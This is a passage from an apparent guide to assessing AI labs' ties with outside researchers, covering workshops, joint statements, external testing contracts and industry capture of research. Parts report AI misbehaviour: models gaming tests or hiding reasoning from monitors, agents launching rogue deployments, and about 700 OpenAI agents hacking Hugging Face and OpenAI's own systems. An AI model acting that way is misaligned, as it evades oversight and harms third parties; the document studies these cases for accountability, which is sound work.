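Labs and outside researchers also meet at workshops and sign joint statements. Both cost a lab far less than a grant programme, and public records of them are less complete. Even a full guest list shows only who attended, so an assessor also needs to find out who ran the event and what resulted from it.

### What to record about an event

An entry for an event should list its organisers, sponsors, speakers, attendance by affiliation, who controlled the agenda, and what followed. The Alignment Workshops show how much of this is public. FAR.AI's *Past Events* lists eight since February 2023, when researchers from labs and universities organised the first for 80 people. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that also gives grants to researchers, now runs the series. The speaker counts below come from its write-ups, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025)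 and *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), and from the event page *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

| | San Diego, December 2025 | London, March 2026 | Seoul, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Over 300 | Over 200 | Unknown |
| Lab staff on programme committee | 2 of 5 | Unknown | 0 of 2 |
| Named speakers from labs | 10 of 37 | 8 of 34 | 1 of 11 |
| Their labs | OpenAI 5, Google DeepMind 3, Anthropic 1, Meta 1 | Google DeepMind 8 | OpenAI 1 |

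These sources don't give attendance by affiliation or name the sponsors, so both entries are "unknown". Counting speakers is a poor substitute for counting attendees because a lab may send twenty people and have only one speak.

All eight lab speakers in London came from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters there. Judging by that workshop alone, an assessor would rank the company far above OpenAI, but judging by San Diego alone would put OpenAI first. Location probably explains much of the difference, so the assessor should combine data from several events in different cities before comparing labs.

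It matters who sets the agenda, because they can leave out an awkward speaker. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) page lists Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Roger Grosse of Anthropic and the University of Toronto among the committee members. The Seoul committee consisted of two academics. Conversations in Seoul were off the record by default, which may have helped people speak frankly, but it means an assessor can examine only the later results.

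### From a guest list to a network

To turn a guest list into a network, analysts make a table with a row for each person and a column for each event, then link two people once for every event they both attended. In this invented example, a lab researcher attended all three events.

| Outsider | Conference (300 people) | Workshop (20) | Working meeting (5) | Events shared with the lab researcher | Weighted link |
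|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 0.056 |
| B | No | No | Yes | 1 | 0.250 |
| C | Yes | No | No | 1 | 0.003 |

Without weights, A has the strongest link to the lab researcher, and B and C have equal links, even though B spent a day at the same table as the lab researcher and C may never have spoken to them. The conference creates 44,850 links (300 × 299 / 2), the workshop 190 and the meeting 10. More than 99% of the links therefore come from the conference, where two linked people are least likely to have spoken.

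Newman's weighting for co-authors works here too. Each shared event adds 1/(*n*−1) to a link, where *n* is now the number of attendees. A's link is then 1/299 + 1/19, or 0.056, and B's is 1/4, more than four times as strong.

The weights correct individual links much better than they correct totals. An event's total weight is *n*/2, so the conference still accounts for 92% of the total in the example (150 of 162.5). A lab could also raise its score by sending more people. Thirty lab employees among the 300 people at the conference would add about 27 to the lab's outside weight (30 × 270 / 299), while two at the five-person meeting would add 1.5. The assessor should therefore give separate totals for small and large events, perhaps divided at 50 people.

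### What happens after people meet

Attendance matters more if it leads to joint work. A follow-through measure takes every pair of a lab employee and an outsider who attended an event and had not worked together before. It then compares them with similar pairs who did not attend together:

follow-through = share of attending pairs who start joint work within 18 months − share of comparison pairs who do.

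Joint work means a paper, a shared dataset or a new project. If 20 of 8,000 attending pairs and 12 of 8,000 comparison pairs start joint work, follow-through is the difference between the two rates, 0.25% − 0.15% = 0.1 percentage points. That is eight extra collaborations among the attending pairs.

The comparison group is hard to choose because people who attend a workshop on monitoring AI agents already work on that subject, and some would have met anyway. A reasonable choice is pairs of people who attended different editions of the same workshop series, matched on subject, city and number of earlier papers.

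Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, avoided the problem by deciding at random who met whom. In early 2012, researchers at Harvard and its hospitals had to attend one of three evening symposia to be eligible for a share of $800,000 for work on medical imaging. The experimenters randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of 28 to 43 people, where they spent 90 minutes discussing posters of one another's ideas. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details. The outcome was whether two people appeared on the same grant application about five weeks later.

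Among pairs who attended on the same night, 0.28% of those in the same room applied together, compared with 0.16% of those in different rooms. This 75% increase is based on very few people. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, about eight more than expected if meeting had no effect.

The published 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 112%, and even this looks too narrow. In the main table, the estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its standard error implies an interval from about −11% to +161%. Meeting probably helped, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

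The effect of sharing a room was concentrated among pairs who worked in the same clinical area. Having previously written a paper together was associated with a difference about a hundred times as large, so the follow-through measure has to exclude existing collaborators. Conditions at Harvard also favoured collaboration, since the participants belonged to one university system and grant money was available. A lab employee may need a manager's permission to start a project with an outsider, so a similar meeting could well have a smaller effect.

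Even at Harvard's rates, an assessor would need about 24,000 pairs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same people appear in many pairs. A workshop with 30 lab employees and 270 outsiders has 8,100 pairs of an employee and an outsider, so the measure is useful only for a series of events. For a small meeting, an assessor would do better to list what each participant did next.

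An assessor who counts only joint papers would also miss other effects of bringing researchers together. *Engineering Serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2019) tracked the Harvard participants' publications for six years. Scientists who had talked at the symposium, and whose interests already overlapped somewhat, were more likely to take up each other's research topics. But those from the same field became less likely to cite each other, which the paper interprets as competition.

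### Who signed, and what they accepted

Some events produce a document, and its list of names is easier to obtain than a guest list. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a two-day meeting Singapore organised in May 2026. The drafters sent a draft to the steering committee and all participants, and revised it over several rounds.

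The 14-member steering committee had no one from a leading lab, although it included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body. Of the 94 people in the main list of contributors, two worked at Anthropic and one each at Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute, which grades the labs, had four contributors and a seat on the committee, so the organisers did not exclude critics.

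No lab accepted an obligation. Contributors took part as individuals, and the document is, by its own description, a scientific consensus rather than a policy document. According to the document, agreeing on research priorities "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". That is a good reason to cooperate, but it also means a lab with little interest in safety could take part just as easily.

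The 18-month follow-through period ends in November 2027, and the result will be hard to interpret. The five employees of the four American labs form 445 pairs with the other 89 contributors. At Harvard's rates, these pairs would produce 0.7 collaborations without the meeting and 1.2 with it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from rival labs on a narrower subject. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and another system can read this text for signs of intended misbehaviour. The 41 authors warned that changes in training could make the reasoning unreadable or misleading. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one at Meta. Another 15 came from outside organisations, including six from the UK AI Security Institute, two each from Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and one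 from METR. The remaining three worked at Amazon, Magic and Scale AI.

An ordinary co-authorship count would produce 345 links between the four labs and outsiders from this position paper. Even with Newman's weights, the links would total 8.6, over six times the total for a joint experiment by two lab researchers and two outsiders. Many-author position papers therefore need a separate entry. Dates matter too, because affiliations change. Korbak signed as an employee of the UK AI Security Institute in July 2025, and FAR.AI listed him under OpenAI that December.

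The paper recommends that developers measure how well monitors can follow their models' reasoning, publish the results with new models, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The authors make these recommendations as individuals and state that their views are not necessarily their employers'. They also warn that firm commitments to preserve today's readable reasoning could get in the way of better safety methods. This is a serious technical argument, but it leaves the labs free to do nothing. An assessor can check whether labs follow the recommendation on publishing by looking for these results in each lab's model documentation.

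The paper did influence research. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed easy-to-run measures of how readable and complete a model's written reasoning is. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reported that newer models could increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which was already casting doubt on the future of chain-of-thought monitoring. It also found that developers might preserve monitorability by training for it.

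Other documents show what a lab can accept when it signs as a company. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement among its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since done so. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed November's Paris Call, which promises shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement.

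| Document | Who signed or contributed | What labs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Individuals from labs and outside bodies | Nothing |
| Paper on monitoring reasoning | Individuals from labs and outside bodies | Nothing |
| Forum agreement | Member companies | Sharing information about threats |
| White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary safety commitments |
| Paris Call | Governments and companies | Shutdown mechanisms |

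In these five cases, labs accepted obligations only in agreements with other companies or with governments. The two documents that independent researchers helped write imposed no obligations.

Even a senior leader's signature may not commit the lab to anything. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed a statement asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. The record should therefore include whether each person signed as an individual or on behalf of the lab, and what action, if any, the signature requires.

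### Why workshops may still matter

The best argument for workshops is that they make more demanding ties possible. A lab is unlikely to give a stranger access to its internal monitoring systems, and a researcher who has never met the lab's staff may not know what to ask for. METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 came eight months after researchers from both organisations signed the paper on monitoring. But Greenblatt had employee-level access to Anthropic's models before he signed that paper with its staff. To test the argument, an assessor could check how often people who get inside access had met the lab's staff at earlier events.

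Workshops also spread methods and unwelcome results. In San Diego, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute told an audience including lab staff that testers could still break the safeguards of every leading model, although some models now took hours instead of minutes. A lab can use such a result without coauthoring a paper with the presenter.

Workshop attendance is about as weak as a $1,000 credit grant as evidence of safety culture, because any lab can easily afford to send ten people to a two-day workshop.

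Guest lists can also exclude critics. To check, an assessor can identify outsiders who published something damaging about a lab in the past two years, then compare how often they and similar researchers appear on the programmes of events the lab hosts or helps to plan. Invitation lists would be better data than programmes because some critics decline, but organisers seldom publish them. When an outside body picks the speakers, as Singapore and FAR.AI did, the organiser, rather than the lab, deserves credit for including critics.

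## Reading the terms on which outsiders test a lab's models

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, METR, then a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of it. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that this work should not be called an audit, though a record of ties would list it as a pre-release test by an independent body. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect the release. It could not retrain the model and never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

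Three years later, METR worked with OpenAI again on very different terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. A count of ties would record one test of OpenAI in each case and miss the difference in terms.

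### What outsiders test, how deeply and for how long

Most outside tests examine a single model before its release. The Future of Life Institute compiled these three records from company documents and survey answers.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named testers | UK AI Security Institute | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, the British and American government institutes | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
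| Scope | Hacking, misaligned behaviour | Scheming, biology, hacking | Weapons, loss of control, hacking, manipulation |
| Deepest access | Unreleased version with its full reasoning visible | Version without safety training; visible reasoning for testers who need it | Version with safety filters off |
| Longest access | Not specified | 2–3 weeks | 2–3 weeks |
| Finished before wide use inside the lab? | Not specified | No | Not specified |
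| Publication | By the tester, after company review | By the tester, with OpenAI's approval for pre-release results | Google DeepMind's own summary |

An assessor needs calendar dates to judge whether a finding could have changed the release, but none of these records has them. An older record from the Future of Life Institute does show that the UK AI Security Institute got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic released the model. A week may be enough time to find an obvious fault, but it leaves little time to fix it.

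Wide internal deployment is a deadline for outside testing that matters, as well as public release. OpenAI's outside testers finished with GPT-5.5 after the company had deployed it widely to its own staff, whereas Meta's finished with Muse Spark before the equivalent stage. Testing that ends between internal deployment and release can protect customers, but it comes too late to protect the lab's own systems. METR's report addresses this gap by assessing each company's internal use of AI from 16 February to 16 March 2026, rather than one model at its launch.

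Depth of access determines which faults a tester can find. With ordinary access, a tester sees only what customers see. If the lab switches off the filters that block harmful answers, the tester can learn more about what the model can do. A "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, removes the refusals as well. Visible reasoning helps a tester notice a model that is underperforming on purpose. With white-box access, the tester can also examine or alter the model's internal calculations. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need this, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test and may not mention the test in its written reasoning. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists such access among its examples of what is adequate, but none of the three records mentions it.

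Labs have a legitimate reason to be cautious, since an outsider with deeper access could leak more or have more stolen from them. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, consulted 39 experts, including some from leading labs, to match types of access with their risks and ways to reduce them. A lab that refuses access on security grounds is more convincing if it can say what the risk is and what precaution would be enough.

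The durations in the table are the longest that any tester had, so other testers may have had only days. Google DeepMind's maximum has fallen since Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it was between three and five weeks, although the company has since started naming its testers.

Assessors should be wary of generous terms that nobody outside the company can confirm. In 2025 xAI reported giving outsiders more than five weeks with a helpful-only model, but did not name them. Z.ai reported giving an academy under a Chinese ministry unlimited queries and the right to publish without the company's approval. As reported, these terms were among the best of any company. For its July 2026 index, the institute found no details of outside testing in the documentation for xAI's model, and Z.ai answered that it had commissioned none before release. The two companies' latest overall grades are F and D−.

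### Who sees the data, and who approves the report

A lab that keeps a tester's questions could train its next model to answer them well, which would ruin the test. The European code therefore bars companies from storing or analysing test runs without the tester's permission. Google DeepMind reports that it neither logs nor keeps test runs unless the tester agrees to share them. OpenAI offers the same on request when technically feasible, which is not always the case before a release.

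Testers accept restrictions too. METR lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see an unreleased model's outputs, and it tells all staff to base any comment about a lab on public information. Staff may say that a lab's safety policy lacks some component, but they may not say that no lab is close to a certain capability. Rules like these make labs more willing to share secrets, but they may also prevent the outsiders who know most about a lab from correcting a false public impression of it.

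The signalling example at the start depended on the right to publish, and OpenAI has made part of its standard wording on this public. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to submit any publication for written approval. They also make confidential anything a tester discovers by using a "non-public model", defined as any version that OpenAI has not released by the proposed date of publication. If a tester finds a fault in an early version and OpenAI releases a later one instead, the early version is still non-public, so the tester needs permission to describe the fault even after the release.

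OpenAI checks these publications for factual accuracy as well as for secrets. Checking accuracy is reasonable, but it gives the company a say when it and the tester disagree about what a result means. OpenAI has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, so the clause does not block all publication. Under the terms in one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, but few people will still be using the model by then.

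Another clause makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester who signed it could not disclose them to an assessor without OpenAI's permission. If a tester declines to describe its contract, the assessor should therefore ask the lab.

### Redaction and the silent exit

METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*. It wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their feedback.

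The companies thus controlled some of the evidence but not the conclusions, though the two are hard to separate in practice because readers judge a conclusion by the evidence printed with it. METR acknowledged that the report omits several interesting details supporting its main claims. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions. Readers have no way to check this assurance that the conclusions hold.

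METR also offered each company a "silent exit", which let the company leave for any reason, without public notice, until it had approved some non-public information for the report. Since approval came after the private reports, a company could apparently read METR's findings about it and then decide whether to stay. The report names the four companies that stayed, so an outsider can't tell whether a fifth joined and left.

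Such exits can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose eight companies join a similar scheme, the tester finds serious problems at four, and two of those four leave. The public report then covers the remaining six companies and shows serious problems at two of them, or a third, although the true share was half.

A silent exit also weakens participation as a signal. The unserious lab in the signalling example would refuse to let outsiders publish freely, but if it can leave silently, it can join, take credit if the findings are mild and leave if they are not. Staying to the end is therefore better evidence than joining. All four companies stayed for a report that found their agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the finding did little damage to any one company's reputation.

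METR openly explained that it accepted these terms because its work relies on strong relationships with companies. It acknowledged that this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Dropping a weak and marginal claim is normal editing, but readers cannot tell whether METR would have dropped a flattering claim of the same quality. METR stands by its conclusions, which were uncomfortable for the companies. One reader replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which fairly describes any scheme that companies are free to leave.

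### Does the lab have to respond?

Publishing a finding in full does not guarantee that it will change anything. METR's summary of the pilot mentions no duty for the companies to respond, but other arrangements have led to a response. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR (2026) published a review of the February version and a second review of a revised document it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision, and promised to update its review if any further changes affected its opinion. METR (2026) followed the same procedure in May for Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research. If a lab ignored such a review, the criticism would remain public alongside the lab's own report.

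An assessor who searches only by model can easily miss independent reviews of a company's safety evaluations. The Future of Life Institute looked for such reviews and found none mentioned for the nine models it examined. Its Anthropic model was Claude Opus 4.7, but METR had reviewed reports centred on Opus 4.6. Assessors should therefore search by company as well.

OpenAI took a similar approach with its open-weight model gpt-oss. Outside experts spent several weeks reviewing how it had estimated the worst that someone could do by retraining the model. OpenAI then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is a good standard for a response because an assessor can judge the reasons, but it was voluntary, and OpenAI could decide not to follow it next time.

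Illinois will remove some of this choice through SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer can pay for the work, but neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, so no company could drop out unnoticed. But the audit covers only whether a developer has met its obligations under its own safety framework, so a lab with a weak framework could pass.

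### After the break-in at Hugging Face

Agreements made in calm conditions don't show how a lab treats outsiders when it is in trouble. OpenAI was in trouble after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 29 July it agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research for an investigation by the three people described earlier, and METR's report sets out those terms in unusual detail.

The investigators had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behavior. OpenAI had asked for the last question. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. According to the investigators, OpenAI set the period as 26 June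 to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later.

All seven questions concern the agents and their test, not the company's behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded similar behaviour during training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes critics asking why OpenAI had not stopped the test and paused training once it discovered that the agents had built a message board. The outsiders had no mandate to answer that question, although it is the most useful one for assessing safety culture.

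The outside investigators had only partial access. METR had just published a proposal for investigations of this kind that would let outside experts run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model, which the company said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too, and the investigation's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts with raw reasoning and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

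OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. When they raised questions about the data in their draft reports, the company invited them back twice, for six days in all, and supplied far more transcripts than the 285 or so they had started with. This is the best evidence in the company's favour, because a lab that wanted only the appearance of an investigation could have held them to two days and let them publish with a caveat about incomplete data.

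The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits, mostly to have an OpenAI model read the transcripts. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They had little alternative, since three people could not have read that much material in six days. A better agreement would include funding for a second analysis with another company's model, though the lab would then have to share its transcripts outside the company or run the competitor's model internally.

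OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The private report had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on the draft. As in the earlier pilot, they disclosed that relationships had affected their judgement calls. This time they also worried that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after the next incident.

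The outside researchers published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, which they had not seen beforehand. Their report revealed that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's account omitted the number, although the company confirmed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The terms therefore allowed the researchers to publish at least one embarrassing fact that the company had not volunteered.

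A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested laws to require both after serious incidents. A law or a standing agreement would have the advantage of fixing the scope before anyone knew what had gone wrong, whereas OpenAI decided what the outsiders could ask when its own inquiry was already under way.

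### A checklist for grading an agreement

The checklist below has three grades. Publicity means the lab gets credit for the tie at little risk. Scrutiny means an outsider can find faults and has a fair chance of reporting them. Accountability means the lab cannot easily prevent or ignore a bad result. For each term, an agreement gets the highest grade whose description it fully meets. The last column applies this rule to the *Frontier Risk Report*.

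| Term | Publicity | Scrutiny | Accountability | *Frontier Risk Report* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and timing | A product already on sale | An unreleased model | The strongest internal models, on a binding schedule | Scrutiny: internal models, but only a tentative plan to repeat |
| Depth | What customers get | Filters off or reasoning visible | Whatever the questions require, including a model's internals | Scrutiny: raw reasoning and company information |
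| Time | Too short for the planned tests | Enough for the planned tests | The tester can extend it | Scrutiny: a one-month window |
| Who sees the evidence | Lab staff | The tester | The tester and a regulator or second reviewer | Scrutiny: METR |
| Publication | The lab's summary | The tester's report, if the lab approves | The tester's report, without approval | Accountability: no company could veto it |
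| Redaction | Unlimited and unannounced | The tester discloses important removals | Only for listed reasons, with each removal marked | Scrutiny: METR judged which were important |
| Withdrawal | Secret | Public | Impossible once testing starts | Publicity: the silent exit |
| Response | None | A public reply | A fix or an explanation by a deadline | Unknown: the summary mentions no duty |

Averaging these grades would be misleading, because one weak term can undo a strong one. The right to publish without approval is worth much less if a company can withdraw after reading its private report. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

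METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. Announcing the participants at the start would raise the withdrawal grade from "publicity" to "scrutiny", because everyone could see who had left. Being named would not hurt a company that meant to stay, so a refusal to be named would be worth recording. But some companies might then decline to join, and METR would lose the access that made the first report possible.

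## Checking whether ties change what researchers study and report

Having many ties to independent researchers may show that a lab has influence over its critics rather than that it welcomes criticism. Capture occurs when dependence on a company distorts what researchers study, find or say. It can happen without bribes or threats, and without the researchers noticing. Counting ties cannot reveal capture, so an assessor has to examine the researchers' work.

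### Four routes to capture

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies already distort research on their products, mostly without fraud. Its examples come largely from social media, but four of the mechanisms it describes could also operate between AI labs and safety researchers.

Besides selectively supporting friendly researchers, as described earlier, a company can steer topics by funding some questions and not others. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% focused on lack of physical activity and 10% on highly processed food. Each project on exercise may have been sound, but together they drew attention away from the sponsors' products. The wording of a funding call can similarly influence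 methods. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, argue that calls for technical safety research discourage researchers from proposing studies with human participants. Their examples include a grant programme run by OpenAI and the Alignment Project, which a government institute runs, so companies are not the only funders that steer research.

A company can also control what data researchers get or what they publish. Academics in a data-sharing programme with Meta waited almost two years for the data. After publishing several papers, they learned that it left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but outsiders had no other data to check it against. During a later joint study of the 2020 American election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. According to the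 ADM+S Centre, Meta said it had made these changes clear to the researchers at the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that the published papers did not disclose them, so reviewers could not take them into account. For AI labs, the closest equivalents are partial access and contracts that require approval before publication.

Finally, researchers may drop or soften a finding before the company asks, to keep their access. This self-censorship is the hardest route to observe. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that fear of losing access to a platform's data may stop researchers publishing work based on data they collected without permission, but they don't measure how often this happens. In AI safety, there is direct evidence from METR, which has admitted that its relationships with companies affected its judgement calls, though the admission doesn't show how much its reports changed.

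### How selection alone can bias a field

A lab can change a field's conclusions by funding friendly researchers, even if nobody changes their mind. In an invented example, 100 researchers test AI models for serious faults. Half use short question-and-answer tests, and 20% of their papers report a fault. The other half give models long simulated jobs, and 60% of their papers report one. Each researcher publishes two papers a year until a lab starts funding those who use short tests, who then publish six each. The share of all papers that report a fault falls from 40% to 30%.

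| Stage | Papers using short tests | Papers using long tests | Share of all papers reporting a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 100 | 100 | 40% |
| After the funding | 300 | 100 | 30% |
| After half the long testers leave the field | 300 | 50 | 26% |

The researchers who run long tests leave because universities prefer to hire people with more publications. Someone who reads the whole literature would now think that faults are rarer, even though the models are no safer and no researcher has altered a method or a result. The lab may not have intended this. Its staff might sincerely prefer short tests because such tests are cheap and easy to repeat.

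Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a case from heart medicine in which drug companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Many of these scientists became prominent because of that funding.

So checking papers one at a time cannot rule out capture. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* makes a similar argument about philosophers funded by the AI industry. A grant doesn't make a sound argument unsound, but it may influence which questions a philosopher raises and how much space they give the strongest objections.

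### Ties in social media research

Social media researchers depend on companies for data much as safety researchers depend on labs for models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals. They searched public records for authors who had received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked there, or written papers with the companies' employees. They checked the funding and employment ties by hand. A paper counted as tied if at least one author had a tie recent enough for the journal to require disclosure.

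By this standard, 49% of the papers had a tie, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere in the text. UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) quotes a summary from *Science* that matches this gap. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The definition of a tie is broad. A paper with ten authors counts as tied if one of them co-wrote something with a Google employee three years earlier, even on an unrelated subject. Past collaboration was the most common kind of tie. The 49% is therefore the share of papers exposed to possible influence, not the share that were influenced.

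The study's measure of concentration, the Gini coefficient, also needs care because much of it reflects how many authors had no ties. The coefficient is 0 if every author has the same number of company-years and close to 1 if one author has them all. For the 1,210 authors it was 0.919, but 79% of them had no disclosable tie. If those authors also had no company-years, the coefficient would be 0.79 even if everyone else had equal amounts. Among the other 21% alone, it would be about 0.61, which is still a good deal of inequality.

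The best evidence of influence is in which topics researchers study. Papers about why people share misinformation had ties more often than the 49% average, while papers about how the platforms themselves work had them less often. Papers on mental health, political behaviour and social networks were close to the average. Companies presumably prefer research that blames users to research that blames their products, so this pattern could result from companies steering researchers' choice of topics or from their backing people who already studied misinformation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they did not test whether authors with ties reached different findings on the same question.

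The authors disclose ties of their own. Two of them belong to a university centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft, one of the four companies in the study.

### Company money in AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It identified company funding from the papers' acknowledgements, so it missed any support that wasn't listed there. The median paper with company funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

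They also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. But they calculated these shares by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. This calculation tends to favour small groups, and the company-funded group was by far the smallest. The medians are better evidence because they don't have this bias.

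The paper's title also includes "greater insularity", which here refers to citations rather than co-authors, but the result is weaker than the title suggests. Authors with company funding gave other company-funded papers a share of their citations only two percentage points above the average for all types of funding. The other two groups favoured papers from their own group more strongly.

Company-funded papers may get more citations because companies pick strong researchers or pay for widely used software and datasets. The higher citation counts don't show that the money changed a finding, but they do mean that any bias in company-funded work would probably spread further than the same bias elsewhere.

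Researchers in AI safety and ethics have doubts about company evidence. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 of them and interviewed 17. One interviewee, a policy manager at a nonprofit, worried that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business reason to make their models look robust. The study was about attitudes to research with human participants, so it reports opinions about influence but doesn't measure it.

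### What medicine has measured

Researchers have studied sponsorship in medicine for decades, with far more data than is available in AI safety. *Randomised trials in context* cites an analysis of 546 registered drug trials, in which 85% of industry-sponsored trials had a favourable outcome, compared with 50% of government-sponsored ones. Among trials with a nonprofit sponsor, 85% had a favourable outcome if a company also contributed and 62% if none did.

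The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined evidence from 75 papers comparing sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
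|---|---|---|
| Product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The result on harms comes from only four papers and is consistent with an effect in either direction. Sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method and did better on blinding, which means hiding from patients or doctors who gets which treatment. Cochrane concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checks can't detect.

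One innocent explanation for part of the gap is that companies may pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think are better, as *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* notes. A less innocent explanation is that they test their drugs against weak alternatives. In 157 trials of biologic therapies, which are drugs made from living sources, *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found that companies more often compared their product with a placebo or with nothing. Those trials could be conducted honestly and still give a doctor little help in deciding which drug to prescribe.

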